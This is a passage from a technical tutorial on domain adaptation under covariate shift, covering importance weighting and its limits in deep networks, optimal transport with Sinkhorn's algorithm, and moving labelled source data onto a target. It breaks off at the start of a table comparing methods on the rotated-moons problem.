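One way to reduce the number of dimensions is to compute the weights in a latent space, a smaller set of learned features, which *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies. But the features may leave out information that matters for the label. Johansson and colleagues show that the labelling rule can then differ between source and target given the features, even if it is the same given the full input. Cai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left education out of their employment model.

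### When the model needs weights

Whether weighting is worth this loss of data depends on whether the model can represent the true labelling rule. Suppose the rule is y = x² plus some noise, m = 2, and we fit a straight line. The best line for the source is y = 1, and the best line for the target is y = 4x − 3. Excluding the noise, their mean squared errors on the target are 34 and 2, respectively. With enough source data, unweighted training finds the source line and weighted training finds the target line. If we fit a quadratic curve instead, both methods find y = x², and the weights only make the estimate noisier.

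Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that, for models trained by maximum likelihood, parameters that reproduce the true labelling rule minimize the average loss over any distribution of inputs. This is because the expected log-loss at each input is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Shimodaira proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, for large samples, the density ratio is the best weight if the model can't represent the true labelling rule, and equal weights are best if it can.

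His second result compared only different ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to all methods. If a model with a fixed number of parameters contains the true rule, and the sample is large enough, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The extra target error is of order

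Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / n,

where Iₛ and Iₜ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. The inverse of Iₛ measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training on source data, and Iₜ measures how much errors in the parameters cost on the target.

For a line through the origin with normal inputs and noise of variance 1, the extra error of the unweighted fit is (m² + 1) / n. The corresponding large-sample formula for the weighted fit is exp(m²)(4m² + 1) / ((m² + 1)n). At m = 2, the extra error is 5/n without weights and about 186/n with them. The unweighted line can safely extrapolate to the target here because the true rule is also a line.

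A model's flexibility alone is not a good enough reason to drop the weights. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so flexible that they approximately contain the true rule. Sugiyama and colleagues answered a similar argument in 2008. They pointed out that very flexible models have high variance, so in practice we have to choose a model of intermediate complexity, and cross-validation needs weights to make that choice correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover nonparametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, and Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that unweighted training can be suboptimal for these models. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites a result by Yu and Szepesvári showing that estimators which plug in a fitted regression generally converge more slowly than kernel mean matching.

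### Flattened and clipped weights

A compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, w(x)^γ is proportional to exp(γmx), as are the exact weights for a target centred at γm, so flattening corrects for only part of the shift. The results for the straight line fitted to y = x² with m = 2 are as follows.

| Exponent γ | Centre of the target that the weights fit | Effective sample size from 1,000 points | Target error with unlimited data |
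|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 0 | 1,000 | 34 |
| ½ | 1 | 368 | 7 |
| 1 (full weights) | 2 | 18 | 2 |

Half the correction removes most of the bias in this case and keeps twenty times as much data as the full correction. Shimodaira found that the best weights for moderate sample sizes lie between the two extremes, and he selected them with an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss. Importance-weighted cross-validation is another common way to choose γ, but it scores the models with the full weights, so the scores are also noisy when those weights leave only 18 effective examples. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) criticizes choosing a single exponent because this ignores uncertainty about how much to correct, and proposes averaging models with different degrees of correction.

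Clipping instead replaces every weight above a ceiling c with c. With m = 2 and a ceiling of 10, the effective sample size rises from 18 to about 154. However, the clipped weights average only 0.72, so 28% of the target goes uncounted, all of it at inputs that are much more common in the target than in the source. An error rate estimated with the clipped weights will therefore be too low on average, by 28 percentage points if the model is wrong on all of the uncounted part. Still, Ge and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues proved a form of kernel regression with clipped weights to be optimal in the worst case when Eₛ[w²] is finite, even if the weights have no upper bound.

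### Why weights fade in deep networks

Weights are meant to influence which training examples a model gets right when it can't get them all right, but many deep networks have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the predictions. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the share of test images labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong. Removing images of one class from the training data did change the predictions.

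The reason is that the usual cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example falls roughly as exp(−u), where the margin u measures how far the network's score is on the right side of the boundary. A weight of 256 changes this to 256 exp(−u) ≈ exp(−(u − 5.5)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. Training keeps increasing the margins after the network has separated the classes, so this fixed difference matters less and less.

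Xu and colleagues proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear model converges to the boundary that keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible. This holds however the examples are weighted, provided the weights are bounded. Convergence is very slow, with a gap that shrinks like 1 / log t after t steps. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights still affect the boundary that training converges to.

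How much the effect of the weights fades in practice therefore depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern in the language model BERT, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, keeps the margins from growing indefinitely and restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfactory that the strength of the correction depends on the penalty or the stopping time, because it isn't clear how to set either for that purpose.

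*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes methods that learn the weights during training. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple weighting model jointly with a classifier on toy data, the weights converged to a constant, which has the same effect as no weighting.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function instead of the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/u, where u is the margin. A weight of 256 then has the effect of dividing the margin by 256, instead of subtracting 5.5 from it as with an exponential tail, so the effect doesn't fade as margins grow. On cat and dog images with ten cats for every dog, and on a small set of face photographs, test accuracy was up to 9 percentage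 points higher with this loss than with weighted cross-entropy. It did even better with the weights raised to a power of 3/2 or 2, the opposite of flattening them. In their theoretical example, where one class is τ times as common as the other in training but equally common in the target, the rarer class needs a weight of about τ³, although the density ratio would give τ. The weights that make the loss an unbiased estimate of target risk therefore don't always train the best classifier.

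Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, and Wang and colleagues weighted classes and subgroups, so neither experiment directly tested weights for covariate shift. The explanation should still apply, because it doesn't depend on where the weights come from. The fading of the weights' effect would do no harm if the network had learned the true labelling rule, but perfect accuracy on the training data doesn't show that it has. In the square example, the rule "left half" also fits every source label.

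## Optimal transport and how it is computed

Optimal transport moves the source examples so that they follow the target distribution, at the least total transport cost. It keeps each example's weight fixed, whereas importance weighting changes the weights and leaves the examples in place. Because it moves examples, optimal transport can be used even in regions where the source has none. The computation uses only inputs, so keeping an example's label after the move requires a separate assumption.

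### Monge's problem

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how a worker could shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. In modern terms, the pile is the source distribution, the new shape is the target distribution, and c(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit of mass from x to y. We look for a transport map T, a function that sends each source point to a single place, that solves

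minimize Eₛ[c(x, T(x))] subject to T(x) following Pₜ when x follows Pₛ.

Such a map may not exist. In the earlier example, groups A and B make up 90% and 10% of the source but half each of the target. If the group is the only recorded input, all group A patients have the same input, so a map has to send them all to the same group. That group would then contain at least 90% of the patients, so no map can produce the target's equal split. The same problem arises whenever the target has more distinct points than the source, because a map cannot send one point to two places.

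Even when maps exist, finding the best one is hard. There are already more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to match 70 source points one to one with 70 target points (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018, *Computational Optimal Transport*).

### Kantorovich's transport plan

In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle by allowing mass to split. He replaced the map with a transport plan, a table whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from source point xᵢ to target point yⱼ. If these points have weights aᵢ and bⱼ, and Cᵢⱼ = c(xᵢ, yⱼ), the problem becomes

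minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every j, and every Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Under the constraints, all the mass leaves each source point and each target point receives exactly its share. At least one plan always meets them, namely Pᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ. The objective and the constraints are linear in the Pᵢⱼ, so this is a linear program, a type of problem for which reliable algorithms have existed since the 1940s.

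In the two-group example, suppose that changing group costs 1 and staying costs nothing. The best plan then costs 0.4.

| | To group A | To group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| From group B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The plan moves 40% of all source patients from group A to group B, rather than giving group B patients more weight. If these patients keep their labels, 80% of the new group B has labels from group A. This would be badly wrong under covariate shift, but it could be right if the target hospital records the groups differently.

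If both domains have the same number of points and all points have equal weight, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so splitting a point's mass does not lower the total cost. A theorem usually credited to Yann Brenier gives a similar result for continuous distributions. If the cost is the squared distance, the source has a density, and both distributions have finite variance, there is exactly one optimal plan, and it is a map.

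With finitely many points, the optimal plan may not be unique. In Peyré and Cuturi's example, the source points are at two opposite corners of a square and the target points are at the other two. Moving both source points sideways is optimal, and so is moving both vertically. With the labels from the earlier square example by Johansson and colleagues, which are 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half, moving the points sideways would keep both labels correct, but moving them vertically would make both wrong.

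### Wasserstein distances

The least cost also measures how far apart the two distributions are. If d(x, y) is the distance between two points, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p = (min Σᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)^p Pᵢⱼ)^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all transport plans. W₁ is the average distance that mass travels under the best plan. W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance, so it penalizes a few long moves more heavily. For p ≥ 1 these are distances in the strict sense: they are symmetric, they satisfy the triangle inequality, and they are zero only when the two distributions are the same.

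In a small example, the source points are at 0, 1 and 3 and the target points are at 2, 3 and 6, all with weight 1/3. Because the weights are equal, we only need to compare the six one-to-one matchings to find an optimal plan.

| 0 goes to | 1 goes to | 3 goes to | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7/3 | 17/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7/3 | 19/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7/3 | 29/3 |
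| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7/3 | 37/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 35/3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 41/3 |

So W₁ = 7/3 and W₂² = 17/3, which makes W₂ about 2.4. The top row matches the points in sorted order, which is always optimal for both distances in one dimension. For squared distance, this is because if x < x′ and y < y′, crossing the two matches raises the total squared distance by 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y).

Four matchings tie for the lowest total distance, the cost used in W₁. None of them moves a point to the left, so the total distance in each is the sum of the target points minus the sum of the source points, 11 − 4 = 7. Only one matching minimizes the squared cost, and it sends the source point 3 to 6 even though there is already a target point at 3. If the source points have labels, the four tied matchings can give the target points different labels, so the choice of cost can affect the labels even when the data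 stay the same.

The plan also depends on the units of the inputs. If one input is height and another is temperature, recording height in millimetres instead of metres makes height differences a thousand times larger, so they will largely determine the plan.

### The dual problem

Every transport problem has a second formulation, called its dual, which Peyré and Cuturi explain with prices. A haulage firm offers to collect each unit of mass at xᵢ for a price fᵢ and to deliver each unit to yⱼ for a price gⱼ. The customer accepts only if fᵢ + gⱼ is never more than Cᵢⱼ, the cost of moving the unit directly. The firm therefore wants to

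maximize Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ gⱼ subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ for every i and j.

The firm can never earn more than the least transport cost, and with the best prices it earns exactly that amount.

When the cost is the distance itself, a single function φ can supply both prices, with −φ(x) for collection and φ(y) for delivery. The constraint then requires φ to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. This gives

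W₁ = max Eₜ[φ(x)] − Eₛ[φ(x)] over all 1-Lipschitz functions φ.

In the three-point example, φ(x) = x gives 11/3 − 4/3 = 7/3. No transport plan can cost less than the value any such φ gives, so this proves 7/3 is optimal without comparing all six matchings. With many inputs the best φ is harder to find, and some domain adaptation methods train a neural network, called a critic, to approximate it.

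The dual also gives a bound on how much a shift can raise a model's risk. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and the model's expected loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, its target risk can exceed its source risk by at most L × W₁. This bound no longer holds if the labelling rule changes.

### When the supports do not overlap

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source is

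KL(Pₜ‖Pₛ) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) log(Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)),

with an integral instead of a sum for densities. In the example with three points, the target has mass at 2 and 6 and the source has none there, so the ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. If we move the whole target 1,000 units further to the right, the divergence is still infinite, but W₁ rises from 2.3 to 1,002.3. As Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac (2023) explain in *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning*, divergences of this type depend on the ratio of the two distributions and take no account of the distance between points. A training method that tries to bring two distributions together needs a measure that falls as they get closer, and an infinite divergence gives it no direction to follow.

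Importance weights fail in the same places. Here they would keep only the source point at 3.

Transport also avoids the data loss that weighting causes even when the supports overlap. In the earlier example with source inputs from N(0, 1) and target inputs from N(m, 1), the optimal map for squared distance is T(x) = x + m, and W₂ = m. At m = 3, where weighting left almost no usable data, the map moves every source point into the target and keeps the weights equal. But if the labelling rule is y = x² in both domains, a point moved from 0 to 3 keeps its label of 0, although the correct label at 3 is 9.

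### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Exact solvers for the linear program become slow as the number of points grows. In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) proposed a slightly different problem that is much faster to solve:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ − 1),

with the same constraints as before. The added term is lower when the plan spreads its mass over many entries, and ε sets its strength. This is entropic regularization. Transport researchers had used the same idea decades earlier, because real traffic spreads over more routes than the cheapest plan predicts.

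To find the form of the solution, we attach a multiplier fᵢ to each row constraint and gⱼ to each column constraint, and set the derivative with respect to Pᵢⱼ to zero:

Cᵢⱼ + ε log Pᵢⱼ − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0.

Solving for Pᵢⱼ gives

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), uᵢ = exp(fᵢ/ε) and vⱼ = exp(gⱼ/ε).

We know K, so with n source points and m target points only n + m numbers remain unknown, instead of n × m. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them as follows.

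1. Compute K and set every vⱼ to 1.
2. Set uᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ for every i. This makes the row totals of the plan correct.
3. Set vⱼ = bⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ uᵢ for every j. This makes the column totals correct but usually disturbs the row totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row totals are close enough to the aᵢ.

For the two groups, with the same costs as before and ε = 1, K has 1 on the diagonal and exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 elsewhere. The plan develops like this:

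| Stage | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Total from A (should be 0.9) | Total to A (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, step 2 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.900 | 0.685 |
| Round 1, step 3 | 0.480 | 0.384 | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0.864 | 0.500 |
| Round 2, step 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.900 | 0.515 |
| Round 2, step 3 | 0.486 | 0.412 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 0.898 | 0.500 |
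| Limit | 0.486 | 0.414 | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Two rounds come within about 0.002 of the limit. Unlike the exact plan, the limit sends 1.4% of the mass from B to A, even though far more mass has to go the other way.

### How the penalty blurs the plan

The effect is clearest when the source and target are identical. Let both consist of the points 0 and 1 with equal weight, and use squared distance with ε = 1. The exact plan leaves both points in place, so its transport cost is zero. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from the same K as before. Step 2 gives u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 / 1.368 ≈ 0.366, and step 3 leaves both vⱼ at 1, so the algorithm finishes after one round. The resulting plan puts 0.366 on each correct match and 0.366 × 0.368 ≈ 0.134 on each wrong one. In total, 27% of the mass goes to the wrong point, so the transport cost is 0.27.

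In this example the share of mass on wrong matches is 1 / (1 + exp(1/ε)), which is 0.7% at ε = 0.2 and 48% at ε = 10. As ε grows further, the share approaches one half, the value it would have if the costs had no effect on the plan. If the two source points have different labels, this is also the share of each target point's mass that comes with the wrong label. Barycentric mapping, which averages each source point's matches to get a single destination, would pull the two points towards each other.

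A common correction for the distance, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts the cost of matching each distribution with itself:

S(Pₛ, Pₜ) = W_ε(Pₛ, Pₜ) − ½ W_ε(Pₛ, Pₛ) − ½ W_ε(Pₜ, Pₜ),

where W_ε is the transport cost under the regularized plan. Here it gives 0.27 − 0.27 = 0, as it should. It corrects only this number, and the plan itself remains blurred.

A very small ε also makes the algorithm numerically unstable, especially in low-precision arithmetic, as Lindbäck, Wang and Johansson (2023) note in *Bringing regularized optimal transport to lightspeed*. With a cost of 100 and ε = 0.1, for example, Kᵢⱼ is exp(−1000), which a computer normally stores as zero, and the algorithm may then have to divide by zero. Working with the logarithms of u and v avoids much of this instability.

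A small ε can also slow convergence. For two points at distance 1, the general theory guarantees that each round shrinks the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of at least 4.7 when ε = 1, but by only about 0.02% when ε = 0.1. Peyré and Cuturi say such guarantees are often quite pessimistic. They are in the two-group example, where each round near the limit cuts the error roughly ninefold however small ε is.

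Because ε has the same units as the cost, no single value suits every dataset. If we double all the inputs, squared distances quadruple, and ε must quadruple as well to give the same plan.

### Computing time

The table shows how the time grows with n points in each domain, using the figures that Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues give.

| Method | Time grows like | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
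| Sorting | n log n | Exact distance, in one dimension only |
| Simplex method | n³ log n | Exact plan |
| Sinkhorn, L rounds | L n² | Blurred plan |
| Sliced Wasserstein, L directions, d inputs | L n d + L n log n | Average of one-dimensional distances |

Doubling the number of points therefore makes the exact method take a little more than eight times as long, and one Sinkhorn round four times as long. In 2013 Cuturi described the exact method as prohibitively slow beyond a few hundred points and reported that Sinkhorn's algorithm was several orders of magnitude faster. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because each round consists mainly of multiplying a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do well.

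The number of rounds depends on how close to the least cost we want to get. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that the total time can be nearly linear in n², the number of entries in the cost table. Their bound for getting within δ of the least cost is of order n² log n / δ³, so halving δ multiplies the bound by eight.

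Lindbäck and colleagues developed an alternative solver for graphics processors that also handles penalties that make many entries of the plan exactly zero. It needs on the order of 1/δ rounds, compared with 1/δ² for Sinkhorn's algorithm. In their tests, which included domain adaptation, it found better solutions up to 100 times faster than existing solvers.

Memory is another limit. With 10,000 points in each domain, the cost table has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes in double precision. Sliced Wasserstein distances avoid the table by projecting the points onto random lines and sorting them along each line, but they don't provide a single plan for matching source points to target points.

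### Estimation error in high dimensions

A faster solver doesn't remove the error that comes from having only samples. We want to estimate the distance between two distributions, but we compute the distance between two finite sets of points. The points in two samples from the same continuous distribution will not coincide, so the computed distance is positive although the true one is zero.

In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the typical gap between neighbouring points among n random ones is of order n^(−1/d), so mass has to cross gaps of about this size even when there is no shift. Peyré and Cuturi cite a 1969 result by Richard Dudley that the expected error of the estimated distance falls at this rate for bounded distributions when d is above 2. The rate can't be improved without other assumptions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality for Wasserstein distances. The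 table gives n^(−1/d) without constant factors.

| Dimension d | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Halving the error in a Wasserstein distance estimated from samples takes 2^d times as much data in d dimensions, or about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a thousandfold increase in data barely reduces the error. A positive Wasserstein distance between two sets of images is therefore not by itself evidence of a shift. To check for one, we can compare that distance with the distance between two random halves of the source, provided that all the samples are the same size.

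The rate is better when the data have a simple structure. Peyré and Cuturi report that it depends on the dimension of the region the data occupy, which can be far lower than the number of recorded inputs. For example, if 100 inputs depend on the same three underlying quantities, the relevant dimension may be three. Entropic regularization also reduces the error. For squared distance, its rates lie between n^(−1/d) and n^(−1/2), the rate for an ordinary average, and improve as ε grows. In high dimensions, some blur can therefore be useful in itself.

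### Leaving some mass unmatched

Kantorovich's constraints require every source point to send all its mass and every target point to receive its full share, so even a corrupted target image must receive mass. In the two-group example, 40% of the mass has to move to the other group only because the source and target proportions differ.

Unbalanced transport replaces these constraints with penalties:

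minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + τ D(row totals of P, a) + τ D(column totals of P, b), with every Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here D measures how far the totals are from the original weights, and τ sets how strongly a mismatch is penalized. As τ grows, the solution approaches ordinary transport if both domains have the same total mass. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in a form that also works when totals differ, Σ (p log(p/q) − p + q). The only change to Sinkhorn's algorithm is then to raise the ratios in steps 2 and 3 to the power τ / (τ + ε).

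Partial transport uses the sum of absolute differences for D, so each unit of unmatched mass costs τ in the source and τ in the target. Matching a unit is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 2τ. Another common version fixes the total mass s to be matched and solves

minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s and every Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

An example with one source point and one target point, each with mass 1, shows how the two penalties differ. Partial transport matches all the mass when the cost C of moving one unit between the points is below 2τ, and none when C is above 2τ. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the matched mass p minimizes Cp + 2τ(p log p − p + 1), so p = exp(−C / 2τ). The matched mass therefore decreases gradually as C increases, and 37% of the mass is still matched at C = 2τ.

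With source points 0, 1 and 3, target points 2, 3 and 6, and distance as the cost, partial transport with τ = 1 matches 3 with 3 and 1 with 2, leaving source point 0 and target point 6 unmatched. The total cost is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, compared with 7/3 for matching every point. Full matching is best when τ is above 3.

For the two groups, any τ below ½ stops all movement between them, leaving 40% of the source's mass unmatched in group A and 40% of the target's in group B. Peyré and Cuturi write that unbalanced methods seem to outperform ordinary transport in practice when the data are noisy. But someone has to choose τ or s, and unlabelled data don't show whether the unmatched 40% reflects a change in the mix of patients or a change in patients' recorded groups.

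## Moving labelled source data onto the target

The simplest choice is to keep a source example's label after moving it. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (Courty, Flamary and colleagues, 2015) bases its method on this choice, and much of the later work on transport for domain adaptation starts from it.

### The method and its assumption

The method has three steps.

1. Compute a transport plan from the source inputs to the target inputs. Courty and colleagues use squared distance as the cost because it gave the best average results in their tests.
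2. Use the plan to move each source point to a single place among the target points.
3. Train a classifier on the moved points with their old labels, and apply it to the target.

This works if some transformation T turned source inputs into target inputs and the labels moved with them:

Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|T(x)).

Courty and colleagues have in mind physical changes such as a different camera or a drifting sensor. In the sepsis example, T would be the calibration between the two monitors. Covariate shift instead requires Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|x), so a reading of 1.2 gives the same label probabilities in both domains.

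Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 above 0.5 and label 0 below, and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The least-cost map is T(x) = x + 1, so a classifier trained on the moved points puts its boundary at 1.5. A classifier trained on the original points predicts 1 for every target input. The table shows the target error of both classifiers under three explanations of the shift.

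| What happened | Target inputs with label 1 | Error without adaptation | Error after transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is fixed and extends upward | All | 0% | 50% |
| The sensor now adds 1 to every reading | Those above 1.5 | 50% | 0% |
| The sensor now reads 2 − x instead of x | Those below 1.5 | 50% | 100% |

The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so no test on them can show whether we should move the labels. Importance weighting can't help either, because the domains do not overlap.

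The two assumptions can both hold if T never moves a point to where the labels differ. For example, a new camera may brighten all photographs in a task where brightness is unrelated to the label. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues present transport as a way to match the input distributions under covariate shift, but covariate shift alone doesn't justify keeping the labels, as the fixed rule in the table shows.

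The assumption also means that each class must make up the same share of the target as of the source, because every example keeps its label and its weight. Errors from changed proportions are common enough that researchers have developed methods specifically for them, which a later section covers.

### Barycentric mapping

A plan can split a source point's mass among several target points, but a training example needs one location. Barycentric mapping takes the weighted average of the matched target points. If x′ⱼ are the target points and Pᵢⱼ is the mass sent from xᵢ to x′ⱼ, then

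T(xᵢ) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ x′ⱼ / Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

This location minimizes the total cost to the matched points when the cost is squared distance. If the cost were the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, the minimizer would be the weighted median in each coordinate.

When both domains have the same number of equally weighted points, an exact one-to-one plan moves each source point onto a target point. Otherwise, averaging can produce points unlike any in the target. In the two-group example, with group A coded as 0 and group B as 1, the plan sends 0.5 of group A's 0.9 mass to 0 and 0.4 to 1. Averaging therefore moves every group A patient to 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, a value that no target patient has.

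Entropic regularization adds another distortion. In the earlier example where both domains consist of the points 0 and 1, the plan with ε = 1 moves them to about 0.27 and 0.73, although neither should move. As ε grows, the image of every source point approaches the target mean, which is 0.5 in this example.

Some shrinkage may be harmless. The midpoint between 0.27 and 0.73 is still 0.5, so a classifier trained on the moved points would draw the same boundary. With heavy smoothing, however, all the training points end up near the target's mean, and the classifier must extrapolate to the rest of the target.

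### Which transformations a least-cost plan recovers

Even if the labels did move with the inputs, the plan has to find the transformation that moved them. Many maps turn one distribution into another, and the method picks the cheapest. Courty and colleagues proved that this choice is correct under the following conditions:

- The source has n distinct points, and all points in both domains have equal weight.
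- Every target point is Axᵢ + b for some source point xᵢ, where b is any vector and A is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Such a matrix stretches or squeezes space by positive factors along perpendicular axes.
- The cost is squared distance.

The exact plan then matches every source point with its own image, so all the labels arrive in the right place. To see why, compare the correct matching with one that sends xᵢ to the image of another point, x_σ(i). Expanding the squares shows that the total cost rises by

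Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_σ(i))ᵀ A (xᵢ − x_σ(i)).

Because A is positive definite, each term is positive unless x_σ(i) = xᵢ, so every wrong matching costs more.

In one dimension, A is a positive number. The sensor that adds 1 meets this condition, with A = 1, but the reversed sensor does not, because it has A = −1.

The theorem does not cover rotations, because their matrices are not symmetric, except for the half-turn's, which is not positive definite. Suppose the source points are the four corners of a square, each with its own label, and the target is the same square turned by 60° about its centre. Each corner's true image is 60° away, but the image of a neighbouring corner is only 30° away in the other direction. The optimal plan therefore turns the square 30° that way and gets all four labels wrong.

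Transport would match the square's corners correctly for any rotation below 45°. For k equally spaced points on a circle, the limit is 180°/k, or 1.8° for 100 points. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) reports that transport exactly recovers rotations of finite point sets in the plane "under mild conditions". Those conditions must restrict the angle or the arrangement of the points, because transport mismatches the points on the circle when the rotation exceeds that limit.

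### Using the source labels to shape the plan

The plan so far ignores the labels, even though the source has them. Courty and colleagues add a class term Ω and solve

minimize Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + η Ω(P),

with the usual constraints on row and column totals. The number η sets the strength of the class term, for which they propose two forms.

The **group lasso** discourages plans in which one target point receives mass from several classes:

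Ω(P) = Σⱼ Σ_c √(Σ_{i in class c} Pᵢⱼ²).

Suppose a target point receives a mass of 0.05 from each of two source points. If the source points belong to the same class, the target point's contribution to the penalty is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. If they belong to different classes, it is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

The **Laplacian** term instead keeps similar source points of the same class close together after the move:

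Ω(P) = (1/n²) Σᵢₖ Sᵢₖ ‖T(xᵢ) − T(xₖ)‖².

Here n is the number of source points and Sᵢₖ measures how similar xᵢ and xₖ are. Courty and colleagues set Sᵢₖ to zero when xᵢ and xₖ belong to different classes, so the term doesn't keep them together. They also use a version that keeps neighbouring target points together when the plan maps them back to the source.

Sinkhorn's algorithm can't handle either term directly, so it runs inside a loop. Each round replaces the class term with its slope at the current plan, adds that slope to the costs, and runs Sinkhorn's algorithm on the new costs. The round then moves the current plan part of the way towards the resulting plan.

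Both terms can stop a plan from mixing classes, but neither determines which part of the target belongs to which class. In the one-dimensional example, the maps x + 1 and 2 − x both keep the two classes apart, and one of them gives every target point the wrong label.

### Rotated moons

Courty and colleagues tested the method on a standard artificial problem with two interlocking moons, one for each class. The source had 150 points per moon, and the target had the same number, drawn from the same shapes after a rotation. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on the moved source points. The table gives its average error on 1,000 new target points over ten repetitions.

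| Method | 20° | 40° | 50° | 70° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10.4% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Exact transport | 2.8% | 10.9% | 20.6% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| Entropic transport | 0.7% | 10.2% | 22.1% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| With Laplacian term | 0% | 6.2% | 20.1% | 40.2% | 52.4% |
| With group lasso | 0% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 37.8% | 50.8% |

The group lasso almost removes the error at 40° but helps little from 50° on. At 90°, every version does about as well as guessing. Turning the moons 90° in the opposite direction would have given similar points with the labels swapped, so a match that swaps the labels fits the unlabelled data equally well. A few target labels could show which match is correct.

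The large errors at 50° and 70° have another cause. The plan does not have to be a rotation, and it can lower its cost by moving points across the gap from one moon to the other. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, try to prevent these shortcuts by changing the cost. Their method, ReshapeOT, needs a few source points whose true target positions are known. If S is the average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ over these known pairs, the cost of moving any source point x to any target point x′ becomes

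(x − x′)ᵀ (I + ηS)⁻¹ (x − x′),

where I is the identity matrix and η again sets a strength. This makes movement cheaper in the directions in which the known points moved. Under a rotation, points in different places move in different directions, so a single matrix is too crude. Naumann and colleagues therefore also developed a version that works in the feature space of a kernel, which lets the cost vary from place to place.

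They repeated the moons experiment with 40 known pairs, using target points that were exact rotated copies of the source points.

| Method | Error at 40° | Error at 90° |
|---|---|---|
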